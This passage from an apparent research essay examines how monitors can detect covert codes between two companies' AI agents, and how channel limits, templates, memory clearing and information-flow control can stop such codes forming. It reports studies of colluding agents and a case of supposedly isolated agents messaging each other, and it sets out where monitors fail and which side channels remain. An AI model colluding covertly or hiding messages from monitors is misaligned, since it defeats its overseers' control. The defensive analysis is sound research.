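These figures assume the monitor has both distributions, but it usually has neither. It can't calculate *Q* without the code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, explain why *P* is also hard to obtain. To collect a sample of innocent text, someone must already know which texts contain nothing hidden. Normal writing also differs between models and between training methods. Their discussion concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the same difficulty applies to messages between agents.

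A company could record how its agent writes to other partners and use that as a baseline. But the baseline would go out of date whenever the company updated the model, changed its instructions or entered a busy season. Any of these could raise the frequency of a feature in the agent's messages from 50% to 57%, even if there were no code.

A monitor that doesn't know which feature carries the code has to test many. If it tests 1,000 features with a false-alarm rate of 1% each, a pair of agents with no covert code will produce ten false alarms on average. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the monitor can require a running total of 100,000 for any one feature instead of 100. If the right feature is among those tested, this raises the average wait for detection from 460 messages to about 1,150, a modest increase. If the agents chose a code that strangers could guess, the monitor can start with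 the most likely candidates.

No amount of searching helps when *D* is exactly zero. Anwar and colleagues note that researchers have built schemes with this property, so a monitor that examines only the messages cannot rule out a code.

### False alarms among a million pairs

Covert codes are probably rare, so even a good test would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches one million pairs of agents, of which 100 have a code. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will flag 9,999 of the 999,900 pairs without a code. Even if it also detects all 100 codes, about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

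| False-alarm rate | Codes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Before the monitor has any evidence, the odds that a given pair has a code are 1 to 9,999. The evidence must therefore favour a code by about 10,000 to 1 to bring those odds to even. With a *D* of 0.01, a sequential test takes about 920 messages on average to reach even odds, and about 1,380 to reach 99% confidence.

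A simple first test can still be useful if a better one follows. A second test with a 1% false-alarm rate would cut the 9,999 innocent pairs to about 100, if its errors were independent of the first test's. That condition can easily fail, because an agent with an unusual writing style might trigger both tests.

Somebody also has to act on an alarm. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, an alert in June had led staff to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff let the evaluation continue.

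### Matching messages with later actions

A hidden message is useful only if the receiver acts on it, so the receiver's actions can reveal more than the text. For example, in one of Rose and colleagues' tests, four agents played blackjack and chatted at the table. In 20 games, two of them had privately agreed on a way to hint at which cards remained, so that one could place better bets. In another 20, all four played honestly.

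Other language models read the table talk and looked for anything suspicious. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 coded games and none of the 20 honest ones. Gemma 4 31B flagged all 20 coded games and 19 honest ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games. Sonnet separated the two groups perfectly only when the researchers described the threat and showed it examples of card counting. With examples of a different kind of collusion, it flagged 11 of the 20 coded games and no honest ones.

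The bets were more informative. The receiver's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the state of the cards, compared with close to zero for every other group of players. A monitor could calculate this correlation without finding the signal, even if the pair changed its code before every game. But each game lasted only eight hands, and the correlations for individual games ranged from −0.88 to 0.95, so a monitor would need several games by the same pair.

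The better the delivery agents' code worked, the sooner a monitor could detect it. Suppose the monitor learns afterwards which of the four warehouses ran short, and can see which one the customer's agent had stopped using. An agent with no information would drop the right warehouse 25% of the time and an agent with a perfect code would always do so, which makes each correct choice four times as likely with a perfect code as without one. Four correct choices in a row favour a code by 256 to 1, and seven in a row by 16,384 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the low base rate in the million pairs.

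But seven shortages may take seven months to occur, and the agents could exchange 460 messages in a day. The customer's agent might also have an innocent source of information, such as news of a strike. If the agent would be right half the time anyway, each correct choice only doubles the odds, and the monitor needs 14 in a row instead of seven. Even then, the monitor would know only that the agent knew about the shortages, which it could have learned of in some other way.

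### Changing a message to see what follows

An intervention test checks whether a message affects what the receiver does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains why such tests are needed. In its experiments with simple trained agents, an agent's messages could match its own next moves while its partner ignored them. The paper therefore distinguishes signalling, in which a message depends on what the sender sees or plans, from listening, in which the message changes what the receiver does. To measure listening, the experimenter has to change the message and observe the response.

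For the delivery agents, a test could work like this:

1. The monitor saves the state of the customer's agent, including its memory, just before a message arrives.
2. It gives the original message to one copy of the agent. To another copy it gives a message with the same open content, written when a different warehouse was about to run short.
3. It records which warehouse each copy stops using.
4. It repeats the comparison with messages from other days.

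If the wording carries a code, the second copy will drop the warehouse that was running short when the substitute was written. Without a code, it would drop that warehouse about one time in four, so five matches out of five would happen by chance in about one of every 1,000 five-trial tests.

Swapping in another real message is a better test than scrambling the wording. Language models sometimes respond differently to a request just because it was reworded, so scrambling a message could change an order even without a code. If swapping messages changed orders only by accident, the changes wouldn't consistently shift orders toward the warehouse that matched the substitute message.

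The test requires the customer's company to cooperate, because the supplier can't copy a competitor's or customer's agent. It can also fail if the code depends on the conversation so far, since a message from another day would then mean something different. Swapping messages in the live system doesn't require a copy, but it affects real orders and might alert the agents.

Rose and colleagues' ideal definition of collusion includes a similar causal condition, that the harmful act would not have happened without the communication. In practice they use a weaker definition based on correlation, because a monitor can't always rerun events to check this.

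### Comparing what two readers can use

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither a sample of innocent text nor knowledge of the code. It compares the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the message. Each reader's gain is its improvement in score when it sees the message, and

gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain.

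Suppose both models identify the short warehouse 25% of the time without the message. With it, the receiver is right 85% of the time and the sentinel 31%. Their gains are 60 and 6 percentage points, so the gap is 54 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.9, because the sentinel gained only a tenth as much from the message as the receiver did.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to use private code words while tracking a series of coin flips. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel shared none of the receiver's code words, 0.29 when it shared some of them, and about zero when the sentinel and receiver were identical. Letting the sentinel reason for longer reduced the gap because it worked out more of the code words.

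The size of the gap depends on which models serve as sentinels. In another experiment, the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained to write in a cipher. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed a smaller gap than those based on the newer GPT-5. Tendencies shared with the receiver may have helped the GPT-4.1 sentinels read the cipher, though the researchers suggest that stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the difference. A monitor may therefore benefit from including a sentinel related to the agents it is watching.

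A gap can appear without any hidden message if the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, or if the receiver has background information that makes an innocent message more useful. If the customer's agent has years of order records, the sentinel needs them too. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, since a gap that persists with highly capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

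This measure can also miss a covert code. When one model learned to convey loan decisions through the tone of its summaries, the sentinel could use the tone as well as the receiver could, so there was no positive gap. A code that any capable model can read doesn't count as hidden by this measure, even if a human reviewer would miss it.

The monitor must also choose the right task, because a test about warehouse shortages would miss a code about prices. The monitor has to be able to replay messages safely. The hidden information also has to affect the receiver's answers during the test, but a receiver that recognised the test could deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues' experiments mostly concern a model reading its own reasoning, so they don't show how well the measure would work for two independently built agents.

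### Reading the models' internal activity

A monitor with access to the models can examine their activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads and writes. Rose and colleagues trained small classifiers called probes to find signs of collusion in these numbers. They trained the probes on data from committees of four agents, all running on the same model, in which two had secret instructions to steer the vote. They then combined the agents' probe scores in five ways, such as taking the highest score or comparing the top two agents with the others.

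The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For every model, at least one method reached 1.00 on the committee task. The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining them, to the card game and six other kinds of task, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting. The table shows averages across the five methods.

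| Model | Card game | Six other new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The card game is the closest to covert signalling, and the best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00 on it, while most of the text readers did badly. But 20 honest games are too few to show whether the false-alarm rate would be low enough for a million pairs.

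On the other new tasks, Llama's best method caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the million-pair example, that would produce 38 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

The probes did even worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used a setting from another study, in which two agents sometimes approved each other's work although they couldn't check it properly. Three of the five methods were no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. The researchers are unsure how many of these approvals were deliberate collusion rather than poor judgement.

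The probes probably transferred poorly because they had learned to recognise the instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

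Another probe was trained on agents that had all received the same instructions and could choose whether to join in. It still scored 0.73 with no difference in instructions to rely on, so the activations seem to contain some trace of the decision. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts.

Mohsin and Rahman also found that a threshold set for 1% false alarms on one task produced 2.5% or 4% on another, depending on which task was used to set it. Among a million pairs, that would mean 25,000 to 40,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Resetting the threshold requires only honest examples from the new task, but whoever is monitoring has to be confident that they are honest.

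Agents that develop a code from scratch would not have been told to collude, so a probe could not detect such an instruction. In both studies, the agents in a group also ran on the same model, and most colluders could talk privately. Monitoring the supplier's and customer's agents would require a probe for each model and access to both companies' systems. A company that rents its model through an online service usually can't see even its own agent's activations, although the model's developer can.

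### When a monitor could decipher the code

Deciphering a code would show whether the agents were discussing stock levels or something more serious. How hard the code is to decipher depends on what the monitor can match the signals with.

In the hardest case, the observer has only the signals and a general idea of what they might be about. This resembles translating an unknown language without any already translated texts. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem. A translator can try many readings and reject those that produce implausible text. In the models analysed, errors became rarer as the unknown language became more complex and as it had more in common with the known one. Complexity helps because a wrong reading of a complex language soon produces nonsense.

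A code for four warehouses is so simple that a wrong reading just produces another plausible list of warehouses. The monitor would have to rely on how often each signal appeared. Suppose two warehouses run short with frequencies *p* and *q*, and the monitor wants to know whether it has confused their signals. The relative entropy between the two readings is

*D* = (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*).

If one warehouse accounts for 50% of shortages and the other for 10%, *D* is 0.64, and by the earlier rule of thumb the monitor needs about seven signals for 1% error. If the shares are 15% and 10%, *D* is only 0.02 and the monitor needs about 230. If all four warehouses run short equally often and in no particular order, *D* is zero, and the monitor can never tell from the signals alone which signal refers to which warehouse.

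Codes with reusable parts, like those the GlossoGen agents built, would be easier to decipher in this way because the parts have to make sense in many combinations. The theory suggests that agents with more to communicate would give a monitor more evidence for deciphering their code, if the monitor had found the signals and collected enough of them.

Stock records make the problem far easier. The monitor could match signals with known shortages and learn the code as quickly as a receiver that is shown the right answers.

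## Which channel restrictions prevent a code from forming

A company can make covert communication harder without having to detect it, by limiting what its agent can send, remember or find out. Computer scientists have studied such limits since the 1970s, originally for ordinary software.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program might do its job properly and also pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong results would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. The supplier has the same problem with its agent, which handles private forecasts and writes to another company.

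Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as saving the data in a file the program's owner can open. Others use things that nobody built for communication. The program could encode data in the customer's bill, since its owner gets a copy, or vary how heavily it uses the disk so that another program can detect the computer slowing down. The slowdown is a noisy signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code would get information through, perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect wasn't zero.

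Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. The alternative was to let the customer determine everything that goes into these channels. For the bill, the owner publishes the prices and the customer works out the total. For the disk, the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless activity until the load matches what the customer specified. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage but limit it. Lampson thought a restricted form of bill would leak only a few bits or tens of bits, though two bits are enough to identify one of four warehouses.

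### Covert-channel analysis

Security engineers later turned this approach into a routine called covert-channel analysis. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes it for US government computers:

1. List the shared resources that one program can change and another can observe.
2. Estimate the most information that each could carry.
3. Close each channel, slow it down, or record its use so that someone can audit it.

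In one of Gligor's examples, the shared resource is a table that holds a limited number of open files. The sending program fills the table or leaves a space, and the receiving program finds out which by trying to open a file. Setting the table's state took 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading it took 12.1 milliseconds, and two switches between the programs took 3 milliseconds each. One bit therefore took 21.15 milliseconds, for a capacity of about 47 bits per second.

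Such estimates are deliberately pessimistic. Analysts assume that the channel has no noise and that the two programs lose no time synchronising, because nobody can predict what the programs have privately agreed. If a sender can use several channels at once, analysts add the capacities together. Agents who start from scratch have no private agreement, so they would begin far below the estimate. A capacity of zero rules out a code, but any other capacity is little help in predicting whether two agents would find one, because it measures what a finished code could carry.

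The US Department of Defense set thresholds in its 1985 criteria for secure computers and gave its reasons in a chapter titled *A Guideline on Covert Channels*.

| Capacity | Guidance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a secure system | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slow channels can be part of the basic design, and reducing them may cost a lot |
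| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | Make auditing possible | Auditing need not slow the system, and it lets administrators find and correct serious leaks |

These numbers make more sense for long documents than for short secrets. A channel at the auditing threshold could carry a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. The current federal rule, which CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces, sets no number. Under it, organisations estimate the maximum capacity of their covert channels and, if they adopt an optional addition, reduce it to a value they choose. None of the standard control sets for federal systems includes the rule, even those for high-risk systems.

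### What a limited set of messages can carry

Suppose an agent may send only *M* different messages, and sends *r* of them a day. The first can be any of *M*, the second any of *M*, and so on, which makes *M*^*r* possible sequences. The wording can therefore carry at most

log₂(*M*^*r*) = *r* × log₂(*M*) bits a day.

The capacity of a noiseless channel depends only on how many different outputs it can produce. Four templates used ten times a day allow 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences, so no code can carry more than 20 bits a day through them. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this principle to software agents.

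The formula covers only the wording, and agents can signal in other ways:

- **Timing.** If the agent can send each message in any of 16 half-hour windows, its choice of window carries up to log₂(16) = 4 bits, twice as much as its choice of template.
- **Ordering.** The formula already covers the sequence of templates, but the agent may also choose which customer order to answer first. Ten orders can be answered in 10! sequences, which adds up to 21.8 bits a day.
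- **Silence.** An agent that may send nothing has five options each time instead of four, which raises the limit from 20 bits to 23.2.

Adding these figures counts some choices twice, since the times of the messages also fix their order, but the sum is still a safe upper limit. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating system for running AI agents, lists similar channels, including message size, and concludes that designers can't remove them all.

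A capacity limit protects a large secret much better than a small one. Twenty bits a day is 432 times slower than the rate at which the 1985 guidance calls for auditing, and a one-megabyte customer database would take more than 1,000 years to leak at that speed. But the agent could name a warehouse ten times a day, and it has a shortage to report only about once a month.

### Fixed message forms

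Free text has hundreds of features that could serve as signals, and a fixed format removes most of them. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) tested a system in which a program checks every message before delivery. The program accepts only certain fields, in one order, with one permitted way of writing each value.

Strict formatting can still leave an agent a choice between equally valid messages. Tailor shows that an agent that can freely choose among *M* such messages can send at least log₂(*M*) bits to a partner that can tell them apart. Designers can prevent this by taking the choice away from the agent, for example by using a public random number to select the message. In the strictest tests, a program designed to recover hidden information did no better than guessing. Leakage was greater in planning and software tool use, where agents had more valid options.

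Letting the agent choose freely among message templates may even help a code develop. If there are four templates, both agents can see what the signals are, so the receiver doesn't have to search for them among all the features of a message. To prevent this, the templates need a rule for choosing among them.

In Tailor's strict mode, each message took about 27.5 seconds because it carried a cryptographic proof that it followed the rules. For most companies, the loss of flexibility would matter more than the delay, because an agent limited to templates can't explain an unusual problem, and each exception that allows free text reopens the channel to covert codes.

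### Rate limits, delay and noise

A rate limit reduces both the channel's capacity and the number of chances to learn a code. At one message a day, a choice among four templates carries 2 bits a day, and the minimum of five rounds takes five days. But the limit also delays urgent messages, and it achieves little if the agent responds by writing longer messages with more room for choice.

Delaying messages can disrupt signals hidden in their timing. Zhao and colleagues propose releasing messages in fixed time windows and padding them to hide differences in length. With one release a day, the receiver can't tell what time the agent finished writing, but a message may wait almost 24 hours. Randomising the clock that programs read can be much less disruptive. Gligor reports that doing this on a VAX computer reduced its performance by only about 5–6%.

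Noise reduces capacity without slowing messages down. If the system replaces the agent's template half the time with one drawn at random from the same four, the receiver sees the intended template 62.5% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. This adds 1.55 bits of uncertainty to a 2-bit choice, which leaves 0.45 bits per message, or 4.5 bits a day. The agents would also learn more slowly, because even a correct interpretation would often fail.

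Random replacement is safe only if all four templates state the same facts. In that case the system might as well choose the template every time, which reduces the capacity of the wording to zero with no added drawback.

### Rewriting by a third system

Another option is to have a third model restate each message in its own words before delivery. This weakens the link between the sender's wording and the wording the receiver sees, while leaving both agents free to discuss anything. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* notes that no later processing can add information about the secret to a message, so rewriting can't either. But rewriting can fail to remove that information, because a good rewriter preserves the facts and therefore the sender's choice of which facts to mention.

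Dineen and colleagues found that rewriting messages weakened codes but did not reliably prevent them, whether it began before or after a code had formed. Rewriting also sometimes changed the facts, and a changed date or quantity could cost a supplier more than the leak would. The company can avoid both problems by giving the rewriter only the order number, date and quantity, and having it compose the message from those. None of the sender's wording then reaches the recipient, but the agents are again limited to something like a fixed form.

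### Clearing memory and changing partners

Lampson's first rule for a confined program was that it must keep no information from one use to the next. Clearing the memory of agents learning a code removes their record of what earlier signals turned out to mean. Talebirad's pairs generally did worse without a notebook, and Dineen and colleagues found that success fell when the receiver lost its history.

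Clearing an agent's memory of its partner also erases delivery preferences, past complaints and half-finished arrangements. If the company keeps these in a file for the agent to read, the file can hold evidence about the code, as can old emails and order histories. Clearing memory doesn't prevent a code that both agents would guess afresh each morning, such as one that pairs the warehouses with the templates in their usual order.

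Changing partners removes the history that two particular agents share. If a supplier's agent deals with ten customers' agents in rotation, and a pair needs five days of contact to learn a code, each pair takes about 50 days to learn one instead of five. But the evidence for this restriction is weak. Ashery's agents met a random partner in every exchange, and each group still settled on a single letter. Swapping one copy of an agent for another also achieves nothing if the copies share their notes. Changing partners has much the same drawback as clearing memory, because each new partner has to learn how the other company works.

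### Withholding results

Withholding results removes the feedback two agents learn from. The network devices in Juba's example had to adapt to a new message format. They relied on a protocol that sends acknowledgements, because the internet's basic protocol doesn't confirm that data arrived.

Withholding feedback from the sender may not prevent a code from forming, because a sender that keeps to one code doesn't need feedback. If the supplier hid the customer's orders from its own agent, the customer's agent would still see late deliveries and could work out which warehouse had run short. Only the customer's company could keep those results from the customer's agent.

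Partial measures, such as making some results unreliable, also slow learning. A company that doesn't want to give its agent false information can report totals instead, for example that eight of the last ten deliveries arrived on time. The agent can judge its overall performance but can't easily match a result to a particular message. However, the agent also takes longer to notice and correct ordinary mistakes.

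### Keeping the secret from the agent that writes

All the restrictions so far assume the supplier's agent knows about the shortage, but information-flow control can keep that fact from the agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels each piece of data with a list of who may read it. When an agent combines data, only people who may read all of it may read the result. For example, suppose only the supplier's staff may read the forecast, while both companies may read the order. Only the supplier's staff may then read a message based on both, and a fixed program stops the agent from sending it to the customer.

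In the simplest version, the system treats everything the agent writes after reading the forecast as based on the forecast, so the agent could no longer write to the customer at all. Fides, the design by Costa and colleagues, puts restricted data in a container that the agent can pass on without reading the contents. When the agent needs information about them, a separate model reads them and gives an answer of a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and the company can decide to allow that. The supplier's agent could check whether an order can leave on Friday without being shown which warehouse is running out.

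Even a perfect code is of little use to an agent that has no information to send. But Fides controls only the direct movement of data, so a customer might still learn something from which actions the agent takes, in what order and when. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule covering the agent's choice of actions, but judged it would block too much ordinary work.

The tests of the system used instructions hidden in emails and documents, not agents that shared a code. The policies stopped every attack in the test collection. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

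| Type of work | No policy checks | Policy checks | Policy checks with Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the checks had hardly interfered and GPT-4o had trouble using the containers. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score with Fides from 41% to 68%, so the loss probably shrinks as models improve. These tests hid data because it was untrusted, not because it was secret, so the loss from protecting a forecast could be quite different.

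### Acting before or after a code forms

Withholding results works mainly before a code has formed. Once the customer's agent has learned what the signals mean, it can keep reading them without feedback. Clearing memory can still destroy a finished code if no copy remains in a file or an old message.

Replacing the four templates also makes the pair start over, unless the code depends on something that carries over, such as the order of the list. To keep the pair from finishing, the company has to change the templates faster than the agents can learn them. With monthly results, learning takes at least five months, so a change every three months would be enough. If results arrive within seconds and the agents exchange ten messages a day, they could learn the new templates in half a day.

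Restrictions that apply from the start burden every pair of agents, including the vast majority that would never have developed a code. A company that waits for evidence can restrict far fewer. In the earlier example of a million pairs, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 10,099. Giving them all new templates would affect about 1% of pairs, most of them only slightly. But detection takes time. At ten messages a day, a monitor that needs 460 messages would take 46 days, and the company can't take back a warehouse's name once the customer's agent has read it.

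### Two companies' agents, step by step

Suppose the supplier's agent answers ten orders a day. It can send each answer in any of 16 half-hour windows or leave an order unanswered. It sends answers in the same window in order-number sequence. At first the agent writes free text, and each answer involves an assumed 50 or so yes-or-no choices of wording that make no difference to an ordinary reader. The supplier then adds one restriction at a time.

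| Restriction added | Options per order | Most the answers can carry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^50 × 16 + 1 | 540 bits a day |
| Four templates | 4 × 16 + 1 = 65 | 60.2 bits a day |
| All answers leave together at 5 p.m. | 4 + 1 = 5 | 23.2 bits a day |
| A standard template replaces any missing answer | 4 | 20 bits a day |
| The system chooses the wording, and the agent chooses only "on time" or "delayed" | 2 | 10 bits a day |
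| A program takes the status from the delivery schedule | 1 | 0 |

The templates give the largest reduction and have little downside if most orders are routine. Replacing missing answers removes only 3.2 bits, and some customers then get a standard reply when the agent had nothing useful to say. At the last step the agent no longer influences the answers, so the supplier hardly needs an agent for this job.

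A supplier that wants to keep using its agent might limit the channel to 10 bits a day. That still allows 300 bits in a 30-day month, 150 times what the agent needs to name one warehouse, so the supplier would also have to restrict learning. If both agents forget everything overnight and neither learns about a shortage until the end of the month, they can't build a code from feedback, because neither remembers the messages that led to the result. This arrangement needs the customer's cooperation, because the supplier can't clear the memory of the customer's agent or hide late deliveries from it.

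The supplier can withhold the forecast from its own agent without anyone's help. The agent would then see only yes-or-no answers about individual orders, so it would have little to reveal even if the customer's agent guessed its code immediately.

The table covers only the agent's messages, but other documents can also carry information, like the bill on Lampson's list. If the agent also chooses which of the four warehouses each delivery leaves from, and the delivery note names the warehouse, its ten daily choices can carry up to 20 bits, as much as the four templates did.
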